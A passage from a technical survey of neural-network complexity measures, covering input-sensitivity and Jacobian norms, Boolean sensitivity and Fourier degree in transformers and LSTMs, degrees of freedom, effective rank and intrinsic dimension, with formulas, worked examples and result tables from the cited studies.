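where D is the number of inputs, K the number of outputs, M the number of layers, H the number of units per layer and σ² the variance of the input noise. Four layers of 500 units and five layers of 165 give almost the same value, and these two networks also had the same test loss after training. More generally, networks with higher sensitivity before training ended up with higher test loss.

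The method requires weights initialized from a standard normal distribution and training without common techniques such as dropout or batch normalization, which rules out most modern networks. The usual initializations give wider layers smaller weights, so networks of every width start with the same sensitivity, leaving no initial differences to compare. Standard normal weights also make the initial outputs enormous. In the four-layer example, (H/2)^M is about 3.9 billion. If some of this scale remains after training, confident mistakes will produce very large losses, which could explain much of the link with test loss.

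### Geometric complexity

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared norm of the logit Jacobian over the training set D:

$$GC(f, D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert J_f(x) \rVert_F^2.$$

The idea comes from the length of a curve. The graph of a one-input function with slope f′ has length √(1 + f′²) per unit of input, which is about 1 + f′²/2 when the slope is small. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) uses the same approximation for the volume of a graph in higher dimensions. The approximation fails for steep functions. At a slope of 10, it gives a length of 51 per unit of input, but the true length is about 10.05.

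In experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Dherin and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches lowered geometric complexity and raised test accuracy, although every network reached zero training loss. Penalizing geometric complexity in the loss also raised accuracy. When they made the network wider, geometric complexity followed the double descent of the test loss, as absolute deviation did in experiments by Gamba and colleagues. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same pattern for sensitivity around training points.

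Of the two main studies, Novak and colleagues found that random labels raised the norm, while Dherin and colleagues found that adding label noise lowered geometric complexity. This is probably because the networks in the first study had to fit every random label, while the noise in the second mainly discouraged confident predictions. Less confident predictions need smaller logits, which tend to have smaller derivatives.

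In the later paper *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024) link the geometric complexity of a pre-trained network's representations to how tightly the network groups images of the same class. They find that this link extends to new classes, which helps the network learn them from few examples.

### Tests from 2026

The benchmark *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) partly supports input sensitivity as a generalization measure. It tested whether measures computed on ordinary CIFAR-10 images could identify networks with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. One measure was the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is related to the Jacobian norm but also depends on the labels.

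The benchmark scored each choice from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst. Choosing by input gradient gave an average score of 0.135, close to the best measure's 0.132. Choosing by accuracy on held-out clean images gave 0.178, and choosing at random gave 0.394. The uncertainty intervals for the input gradient and clean accuracy overlap, so the benchmark doesn't establish which is better. A small accuracy gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on corrupted images, since a network can have low accuracy on both sets.

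The results for the ordinary generalization gap were weaker. Nakai and colleagues varied one training setting at a time and averaged the rank correlations. For the five gradient-based measures, the average ranged from −0.09 to 0.06 across three architectures. This average includes measures unrelated to input sensitivity, so it does not refute the result of Novak and colleagues. But it is a reason to doubt that a correlation across thousands of very different networks will hold when only one training setting changes.

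*Neural Expansion* (2026) points out that the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian does not show how sensitivity is distributed across input directions. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 10 has the same norm as one with a hundred singular values of 1, but it is ten times as sensitive in its most sensitive direction. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, typically only 10 to 15 singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian were clearly above zero, so the network was sensitive in a few directions and almost flat in the rest.

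The same paper measures how far one can move from an image in a given direction before the predicted class changes. Training that encouraged correct answers on altered images lengthened these distances and raised a small MNIST network's accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0%. Training that rewarded confident misclassification of altered images shortened the distances and lowered accuracy to 75.2%, but such training could harm accuracy for reasons other than the shorter distances.

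### Two cases where the norm misleads

A confident classifier can have a very small norm even if the function it computes is complicated. Suppose a classifier with one input between 0 and 1 changes its answer at 1,000 irregularly spaced points. Multiplying its logits by a large enough number saturates the softmax everywhere except in a thin strip around each point. If each strip is 10⁻⁹ wide, there is only about a 1% chance that any of 10,000 random test inputs falls in one. The average probability norm over the test set will then almost certainly be close to zero, even though describing the function requires listing 1,000 positions.

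The logit norm avoids this error because it grows with the multiplier. Like total variation, though, it can give a steep line a higher complexity than a wave. For a linear function Ax + b, geometric complexity is the sum of the squared entries of A. The line 10x therefore has a geometric complexity of 100, while the wave sin(2πx) has a geometric complexity of about 19.7, averaged over x from 0 to 1.

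Novak and colleagues argue that, for natural images, the assumption that the true classification stays the same under small input changes is easier to justify than the assumption that it has low Kolmogorov complexity. They do not claim that a small norm implies a short program, and they warn that the first assumption may not hold for other tasks, such as weather forecasting.

### Sensitivity to training labels

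Generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) measure sensitivity to the training labels instead of the inputs. If μᵢ is the expected value of label i and ŷᵢ is the prediction for that training example after fitting, then

$$GDF = \sum_i \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\hat y_i]}{\partial \mu_i}.$$

A model that reproduces every label has a GDF equal to the number of examples, and one that ignores the labels has a GDF of 0. Fitting a straight line by least squares gives 2, one for the slope and one for the intercept, however steep the line is. A network that memorises its labels has a high GDF even if its softmax is saturated. GDF therefore avoids both errors of the Jacobian norm, but it describes a training procedure on a particular dataset, so it is not defined for a fixed function.

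Zhou and Landsittel (*Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, 2026) adapt generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) to labels that are 0 or 1. They flip about 10% of the labels, retrain the network, and repeat with other labels until they have flipped each one once. After 100 passes through the labels, they estimate how strongly each prediction responds to its own label and sum these estimates. This takes 1,000 training runs for 200 examples.

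They tested networks with one hidden layer on labels that were pure noise:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights and biases | GDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 |
| 8 continuous | 5 | 51 | 99.2 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 |

Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the first network can make at most four different predictions, and its GDF is just below 4. With eight continuous inputs, GDF exceeds the number of weights and biases, and the largest network nearly memorises all 200 labels. Stronger weight decay reduces its GDF from 178.4 to 116.4.

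Zhou and Landsittel also computed an alternative measure, the difference in log-likelihood between the training data and held-out data. The two measures should in theory agree for a well-specified model, but for the largest network fitted to noise, the alternative was 404, more than twice the GDF. They prefer GDF because it varies less between runs and does not depend on the model being correct. However, the alternative is a kind of generalization gap, so the disagreement means GDF can greatly understate how badly a network overfits. Their largest network had ten hidden units, and retraining a modern image classifier a thousand times would take far too much computation.

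## Sensitivity, influence and Fourier degree in transformers and recurrent networks

The input Jacobian is of little use for a function of bits, because the smallest possible change to the input is flipping one bit. Researchers instead count how many single-bit flips change the output. If the output is also a bit, rescaling the logits around the decision threshold does not change this count, which avoids the main weakness of the Jacobian norm.

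### Three-bit majority

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. For example, the majority function of three bits outputs 1 if at least two bits are 1. At 000 and 111, no single flip changes the majority, so the sensitivity is 0. At each of the other six inputs, two bits agree and flipping either of them changes the output, so the sensitivity is 2.

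Average sensitivity is the mean sensitivity over all inputs, which is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5 for the majority of three bits. The influence of a bit is the fraction of inputs at which flipping that bit changes the output. Flipping x₁ changes the majority exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, so x₁ has influence 1/2, as do x₂ and x₃. The influences add up to the average sensitivity, so it is also called total influence. Some papers divide it by the number of bits, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output, 0.5 in this example.

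These quantities also have a description in terms of parities. If one writes each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and every Boolean function is a unique weighted sum of parities. The coefficient of a parity is the average, over all inputs, of the parity times the function. Majority agrees with x₁ on six inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The full expansion is

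$$\mathrm{Maj}(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

The largest parity in it has three bits, so the Fourier degree is 3. The squared coefficients of a Boolean function always sum to 1, so one can read them as shares. Majority has three quarters of its weight at degree 1 and a quarter at degree 3. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of exactly those parities that contain it, and from this it follows that

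$$\text{average sensitivity} = \sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2,$$

where f̂(S) is the coefficient of the parity of the set S. For majority this gives 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5 again. Average sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of degrees, while the Fourier degree is the maximum.

Noise stability measures what happens when many bits can flip at once. Flip each bit of x independently with probability p to get z, and let ρ = 1 − 2p. Then

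$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(z)] = \sum_S \rho^{|S|}\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

With p = 0.1, the stability of majority is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8³ = 0.728, so the output changes with probability (1 − 0.728)/2, or 13.6%. This probability is at most p times the average sensitivity, here 15%.

### Worst cases and averages

In 2019 Hao Huang proved the sensitivity theorem, which concerns worst-case sensitivity, the highest sensitivity at any input. Together with older results, it gives

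$$\sqrt{\deg(f)} \;\le\; \max_x s(f,x) \;\le\; \deg(f)^2,$$

where s(f, x) is the sensitivity of f at x. For three-bit majority, this reads 1.73 ≤ 2 ≤ 9. Huang's contribution was the left-hand inequality, which had been an open conjecture for nearly three decades. It means that a function of high degree must have at least one input where many different flips change the output. Worst-case sensitivity and degree are thus polynomially related, so neither can be very large while the other stays small.

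Average sensitivity, by contrast, can be close to 0 even when the degree is high. The AND of 20 bits outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. Its degree is 20, and so is its sensitivity at that one input. Another 20 inputs have a sensitivity of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 40/2²⁰, or about 0.00004. The average can also be far below the sensitivity at many inputs. The majority of 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, but its sensitivity is 51 at every input with 50 or 51 ones.

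Low average sensitivity limits the Fourier weight at high degrees. If a share w of the weight lies at degree k or above, the average sensitivity is at least kw, so w is at most the average sensitivity divided by k. For majority on three bits and k = 3, the bound is 0.5 and the actual share is 0.25.

### From four-bit functions to language tasks

*A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* (Franco, 2001) introduced the generalization complexity that Valle Pérez and colleagues later computed for seven-bit networks. Franco had already shown that the smallest training set that gives perfect generalization contains pairs of neighbouring inputs with different outputs. The measure counts such pairs, and its first term is average sensitivity divided by the number of bits.

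Franco trained a network with seven hidden units on each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits, using half of the 16 inputs for training and a quarter for testing. The table groups the functions by the first term.

| Score | Functions | Accuracy on new inputs | Training time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 0.88 | 13 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 0.83 | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 0.65 | 67 |
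| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 0.46 | 114 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 0.41 | 137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 0.40 | 158 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 0.35 | 195 |

More sensitive functions took longer to fit, and for functions with sensitivity above 0.5 the network did worse than guessing. Any learner that does better than guessing on some functions must do worse on others. Franco proved that accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all Boolean functions, is exactly 50%, because functions can be paired so that the two differ only on a single unseen input, and any prediction for that input is right for one and wrong for the other. The table also shows that the network's successes are concentrated among functions of low sensitivity.

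With eight bits, families of functions with the same first term generalized differently. Adding the second term, for two-bit changes, brought the families closer together. But the sum can rank functions oddly. With three input bits, the exclusive-or of two of them scores 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, while the parity of all three scores only 1 + 0 = 1, because flipping two bits never changes that parity.

Franco also argued that measures that treat the truth table as a string leave out information about which inputs are neighbours. Sensitivity uses this information and, unlike the Lempel-Ziv score, does not depend on the order in which the inputs are listed.

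Sensitivity is harder to measure on text than on bits, because there are thousands of possible words and most random strings of words are not language. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) replace words only with words that are likely in the context, and measure how much the label varies across these replacements. They also allow whole blocks of words to change together. Replacing one adjective in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" rarely makes a review negative, because the other adjectives make a negative word unlikely there, but replacing all three can. To compute block sensitivity, they divide a sentence into separate blocks, add up the variance of the label for each block, and take the largest total over all such divisions.

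They estimated block sensitivity for 15 language tasks. One pretrained language model, XLNet, wrote the replacements, and another, RoBERTa, usually labeled the results. Simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review had low scores, and tasks designed to require reasoning had the highest. They then compared the scores with how much different models improved on always guessing the most common label. The correlation was −0.71 for a model that averages word representations and −0.82 for an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a stored state. It was only −0.05 for RoBERTa, so block sensitivity predicted which tasks were hard for the simpler models but not which were hard for a large pretrained one.

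Scores based on RoBERTa's labels might have reflected the quirks of one model rather than the difficulty of the task, so Hahn and colleagues also collected human labels for the altered sentences. Scores from the two sets of labels correlated at 0.85 for a sentiment task and 0.91 for a reasoning task. But the labelling model has to be good at the task. When they used an LSTM that performed at chance on the reasoning task, every input got about the same low score.

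The choice of alphabet can change an ordinary sensitivity score even when the task stays the same. For example, a function might separate the letters A and D from B and C. With the codes A = 00, B = 01, C = 10 and D = 11, the function depends on whether the two bits are equal, so its average sensitivity is 2. With A = 00, D = 01, B = 10 and C = 11, it depends only on the first bit, so its average sensitivity is 1. Block sensitivity is less affected by this choice because splitting words into smaller units cannot lower it. Sequence length also affects scores that are divided by length. A function that copies one bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length, but its normalized score is 0.025 for 40 bits and 0.005 for 200.

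### Random and trained transformers and LSTMs

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process all positions of a sequence in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the others. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs using average sensitivity divided by sequence length. They justify this measure partly by saying that sensitivity is polynomially related to Fourier degree, but that is true only of worst-case sensitivity, not the average.

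Most of their random networks took 20-bit inputs. For inputs longer than ten bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings, and they sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each architecture and size. When they drew weights uniformly between −10 and 10, or from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs had much higher sensitivity, though still below the 0.5 typical of a random Boolean function. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap narrowed, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the weight distribution.

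Random LSTMs can be biased towards a maximally sensitive function. Among ten million random LSTMs with five input bits, about one in 30,000 computed the parity of all five, more than 60,000 times the rate expected if all functions were equally likely. None of ten million random transformers did. A recurrent network can compute parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1, so a highly sensitive function can be easy for this architecture to represent.

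Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, and the transformers finished with much lower sensitivity. The comparison is fair because both architectures fitted the same data, but it measures only how they extrapolate. The chance that any two of the 1,000 strings differ in a single bit is about one in 50,000, so the training data almost certainly contain no example of how flipping one bit affects the label.

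On two sets of film reviews, the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested this by replacing words with random ones from the vocabulary, which often produces nonsense, so the scores may be a poor measure of how the models treat real sentences. The result still means that the difference seen on random bits may not carry over to language.

### Sparse functions and wrong labels

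Bhattamishra and colleagues next trained both architectures on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. A function that depends on k bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. One target was the parity of four bits out of 40, with 30,000 training examples. LSTMs fitted all the training data but did little better than chance on new strings. Transformers generalized perfectly, even when 5–20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, which means that they learned the rule without memorizing the errors. Some began to memorize the errors after much longer training.

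Transformers also did better than LSTMs on ten random functions that each depended on five of 50 input bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. Transformers learned all ten, while LSTMs stayed below 75% accuracy on new strings. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all the bits in 40-bit strings, and transformers did not.

Low sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. Both architectures learned the four-bit parity when the strings were only 20 bits long, although its average sensitivity is 4 at any string length. LSTMs and transformers performed about equally well on comparable tasks when string length varied. Transformers also failed on the 40-bit version with only 1,000 examples, and on functions of five bits out of 100. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain the results on sparse functions.

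### Why sensitive functions have sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the bias to the attention mechanism. When a position averages over n others, flipping one bit typically changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute the parity of a long string, the network must amplify this change enough to reverse its answer. It can do so with very large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a layer's values by their standard deviation. If the values are almost equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the differences between them.

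They prove that, unless the weights grow, the average squared amplification must be at least proportional to

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}},$$

apart from a term that vanishes for long inputs. The average sensitivity of parity is n, so the required amplification grows without limit as strings get longer. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like √n, so this bound does not require any growth.

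Such extreme amplification is fragile, because a small random change to the weights usually makes the nearly equal values less equal. This raises the standard deviation, which reduces the amplification and makes the function much less sensitive. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the mean squared change in output after a small random change to the weights. They show that, for long enough inputs and wide enough networks with outputs of +1 and −1, sharpness is at least about the average sensitivity divided by n, however small the weight change. For parity this lower bound is 1, which equals the sharpness if the altered network output 0 on every string.

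This result largely avoids the usual problem that rescaling the weights changes sharpness. It gives a lower bound on sharpness for every transformer that computes the function, as long as the weights stay bounded as the inputs get longer.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but barely rose for majority and for copying the first bit, where it was orders of magnitude lower. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions and used them to predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained on the completed tables had flatter minima.

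If a transformer instead writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only two bits. With this method, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. The difficulty is therefore in computing parity in one pass. The theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it.

### Inputs that no single flip can change

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, replace the average with the full sensitivity profile, which lists how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

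$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

inputs of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large input length N, where D is the width and L the number of layers. The proof assumes that outputs must clear a fixed margin to count as 0 or 1.

Parity has no inputs of sensitivity zero, so the probability that random weights compute it at all lengths is zero. The same is true of a function that copies the first bit, although its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero, so the theorem does not exclude it.

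The theorem applies only to very long inputs, so in practice transformers learn to copy the first bit without trouble, as Kövér and colleagues confirm. For a transformer of width 512 with six layers, the formula gives about N^37.6, which exceeds the total number of N-bit strings for every N from 2 to about 310, so the guarantee cannot apply at those lengths.

Kövér and colleagues argue that random transformers do not have low sensitivity merely because most Boolean functions do. They compare them with a function picked uniformly at random. Each of that function's 2^N inputs has sensitivity zero with probability 2^(−N), so the expected number of such inputs is 1, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. For a random transformer, that probability is 100% at large N. The number of such inputs distinguishes the two even more clearly, since a uniformly random function has ten or more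 only about once in nine million draws.

A symmetry argument also resolves the objection for average sensitivity. Reversing the output of any function of N bits on every input with an odd number of ones means that flipping a bit changes the output exactly where it previously did not, so an average sensitivity of a becomes N − a. This pairs each low-sensitivity function with a high-sensitivity one, so there are equally many of each. Franco's table has the same symmetry, with 424 functions between 0.2 and 0.3 and 424 between 0.7 and 0.8.

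Kövér and colleagues also found that sensitivity profiles remained skewed towards zero after training. But their theorem is about random weights, so it applies to trained networks only to the extent that training resembles random sampling. The results of Pakman and colleagues cast doubt on that resemblance.

### Training on noisy inputs

A preference for low sensitivity helps when the training labels are wrong but can hurt when the inputs are corrupted. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each of the string's bits with some probability before training. They tested whether the network had learned the function that maps clean strings to labels.

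Transformers did well when the target was a sparse parity or the majority of an odd number of bits. For majority, the median transformer usually beat the best of 300 LSTMs. But these targets are unusual because they are themselves the best predictors of the label from a noisy string. For most functions, the best predictor is a different, less sensitive function. For example, suppose the target is x₁ AND x₂ and each bit flips with probability 0.3. Even if both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both original bits were 1 is 0.7² = 0.49, so the best prediction is always 0. This constant function is wrong on 25% of noisy examples, while the target is wrong on 25.5%.

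In 3,200 experiments with random functions of five to eight bits, transformers usually failed to learn the target, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible. Simplicity bias was not the only possible cause, since any learner that minimises its error on noisy data would also move away from the target. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a target that predicted noisy data almost as well as the best predictor but was much more sensitive. The transformers still learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, some transformers learned the target, but only for a narrow range of reward sizes. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorised the training data.

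The reward did not help when the target was the majority of four bits out of 30 and the noise rate was 32%. In that setting, the best predictor for noisy data was much more accurate than the target. A bias against low sensitivity can determine which of two functions a model learns when both fit about equally well, but it is unlikely to overcome a large difference in fit.

### Noise stability for real-valued models

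Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity does not extend naturally to networks with real-valued inputs, because there is no single way to "flip" a real number. They instead propose noise stability, the average of f(X)f(Y), where X is a standard Gaussian input and Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z is a noisy copy of X made with independent Gaussian noise Z. As with bits, this average equals a sum of squared coefficients, each multiplied by a power of ρ, but the expansion uses Hermite polynomials instead of parities.

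Noise stability can also give a tighter upper bound than average sensitivity on the weight at high degrees. Average sensitivity multiplies the weight at each degree by that degree, so a small weight at a very high degree can dominate the total. For example, a function with 99% of its weight at degree 1 and 1% at degree 200 has an average sensitivity of 2.99, which guarantees only that at most 20% of the weight is at degree 15 or above. Its noise stability at ρ = 0.95 lowers that bound to about 11%. For functions without such a tail, average sensitivity can give the tighter bound, as it does for three-bit majority at degree 3.

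Haris and colleagues compared upper limits on high-degree Fourier weight derived from average sensitivity and from noise stability, using four language models reading 256 tokens. For RoBERTa, the limit on the weight at degree 15 or above was 19% from average sensitivity and 2% from noise stability. The noise stability limit was also lower for GPT-2, BERT and Gemma. The researchers did not measure the true weight, so the comparison does not show how close either limit is to it.

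Their other argument against average sensitivity is weaker. A theorem by Ehud Friedgut states that a Boolean function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on few bits. From this theorem, Haris and colleagues calculate that up to 1,024 tokens could each have at least a tenth of the total influence, whereas they found only 5 to 10 in practice. But influences add up to the total, so no model could have more than ten such tokens. Their finding still shows that a handful of tokens, often the first and last, account for much of the influence. They measured influence as the average size of the output's derivative with respect to each token's representation, which is closely related to the Jacobian norm and also grows with the scale of the output.

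A small language model trained with an added reward for noise stability reached high validation accuracy on Wikipedia text in about 75% fewer steps. The reward is computed by replacing random tokens, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each word before and after the replacement. This product is largest when the model is both stable and highly confident, so some of the faster training could come from rewarding confidence.

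## Effective rank and intrinsic dimension of weights and representations

Sensitivity and degree describe how a network's output depends on its input. Other measures count the directions that its weights or representations use. Researchers often take a low count as a sign that the network has learned something simple, but this inference needs checking.

### Effective rank and its variants

The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Rounding and the noise of training leave almost every singular value of a trained weight matrix slightly above zero, so its exact rank is usually the highest possible. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define a smoother count. They divide each singular value σ_k by the sum of all of them, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

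$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all nonzero singular values are the same. Rotating the matrix or multiplying it by a nonzero constant does not change its effective rank. In one of their examples, a 4 × 4 matrix describes four variables whose correlation depends on a number ρ. Its exact rank is 4 for every ρ between −1 and 1, but its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

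Two other smooth counts use squared singular values. The stable rank is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square. The participation ratio is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Del Giudice (2020) describes the general idea behind such counts as finding an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

The table compares the counts for two matrices with four singular values each.

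| Count | Singular values 5, 5, 0, 0 | Singular values 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 2 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 2.56 |
| Effective rank from squared singular values | 2 | 1.33 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 1.12 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.06 |

The second matrix has the higher effective rank under the original definition, but the lower one if the singular values are squared first. Papers differ on whether to square them, so two studies that both report "effective rank" can put the same networks in opposite orders. Some papers also report the entropy itself instead of its exponential, so a value of 2 means an effective rank of e², or about 7.4.

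### Depth and low-rank representations

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deeper networks tend to have representations of lower effective rank. For every pair of inputs, they computed the cosine similarity between the representations that feed the final layer, then reported the entropy of the resulting matrix's singular values. These are the squares of the singular values of the length-normalised representations, so this is the version of effective rank that uses squared singular values, without the exponential.

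They first drew random weights 4,096 times for networks with layers of 32 units and fed each network 256 random inputs. The distribution of effective ranks moved lower as depth increased from 1 layer to 16, both with and without ReLU and with both normal and uniform weights.

In linear networks, which have no activation function, effective rank tends to fall with depth because the layers' stretching and shrinking effects multiply. Suppose every layer keeps one direction at full length and halves another. After one layer, the singular values are 1 and 1/2, and the effective rank is 1.89. After eight layers, they are 1 and 1/256, and the effective rank is 1.03. The directions in random layers do not line up this way, but Huh and colleagues prove that effective rank never rises with depth in infinitely wide linear networks with normally distributed weights.

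The difference persisted after training. Linear networks of every depth can express the same functions if their layers are wide enough, yet on regression problems the deeper ones learned solutions of lower rank. This held for gradient descent, Adam and an evolutionary search, and also when the shallower networks started from weights as low in rank as those of a 32-layer network. The bias therefore does not come only from the optimizer or the initial weights.

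Some of the low ranks occur because the networks failed to fit the data. The same is true of the low region counts that Qi and colleagues found for large sets of random labels. When Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks on linear targets, shallow networks reached zero training loss, but the loss of deep networks increased with their depth and the rank of the target. The deepest networks also had some remaining training error in the experiment that varied the starting weights.

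To test whether the bias helps on images, they took a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers and replaced each layer's weight matrix with a product of several matrices with no activation function between them. This "linear over-parameterization" adds depth without expanding the set of functions the network can compute.

| Matrices per original layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
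|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

On ImageNet, using two matrices per layer raised the accuracy of the eight-layer AlexNet from 57.3% to 59.1%, but raised ResNet18's accuracy only from 67.3% to 67.7%. It did not help networks with 34 or more layers.

These experiments show that the way a set of functions is parameterized affects which of them training finds. They are weaker evidence that low rank improved accuracy. Penalizing effective rank in the loss left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 86.9% and raised CIFAR-100 accuracy only to 57.2%. The extra matrices also change the steps gradient descent takes, which could improve accuracy for reasons other than rank. Huh and colleagues say their claim is about the simplicity of the representations, not of the function.

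### Low-rank first layers

Training can also lower the rank of individual weight matrices. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all strengthen this tendency (*SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*). Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove that in networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, the hidden units' features cluster early in training around a few directions, whose number does not depend on the layer's width (*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*).

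Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, connect low rank to the function more directly. They consider data in which a threshold on one coordinate, x₁, separates two classes, while every other coordinate needs a nonlinear boundary. Under certain technical conditions, an infinitely wide network that training can reshape freely ends up computing, up to a constant factor,

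$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\gamma x_1 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \gamma x_1),$$

where γ is the distance from zero to the nearest data along x₁. The first layer has rank 1, and the function has three linear pieces and ignores all the other coordinates, even if they could also separate the classes perfectly. In this case the weights and the function are both simple.

They then trained networks with 100 hidden units on 2,048 image features from a pretrained ResNet. To test how many directions mattered, they kept one input's component along a few chosen directions and took the rest from another input. If the network still gave the first input's label, it was relying mainly on those directions. They did this in both the "rich" regime, where training changes the first layer substantially, and the "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their random starting values.

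| Dataset | Rich: directions kept | Accuracy, original → mixed | Lazy: directions kept | Accuracy, original → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% → 89.9% | 1 | 92.8% → 90.1% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% → 75.9% | 15 | 80.0% → 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% → 91.5% | 6 | 90.5% → 89.7% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 99.7% → 94.2% | 2 | 99.7% → 99.5% |

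In both regimes, a handful of directions out of 2,048 mostly determined the label, but the effective rank of the first layer fell sharply only in the rich regime. In the lazy regime it stayed high throughout training, probably because the random starting weights still dominated the matrix. Looking only at the weights would therefore not have shown that the functions learned in the lazy regime depend on so few directions. The dependence is also only approximate, since mixing in the rich regime changed the logits by 25–39% even where it did not change the label.

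### Training in a random subspace

"Intrinsic dimension" refers to two unrelated quantities. The first measures how many adjustable weights are enough to solve a task. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with a toy problem in which a list of 1,000 numbers must satisfy ten conditions: the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, one can move in 990 independent directions without breaking a condition, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

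One can't count the conditions for a real network, so Li and colleagues train it inside a random subspace. They write its D weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z,$$

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that starts at zero. Training adjusts only z. They repeat this with larger and larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of an ordinary trained network.

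| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
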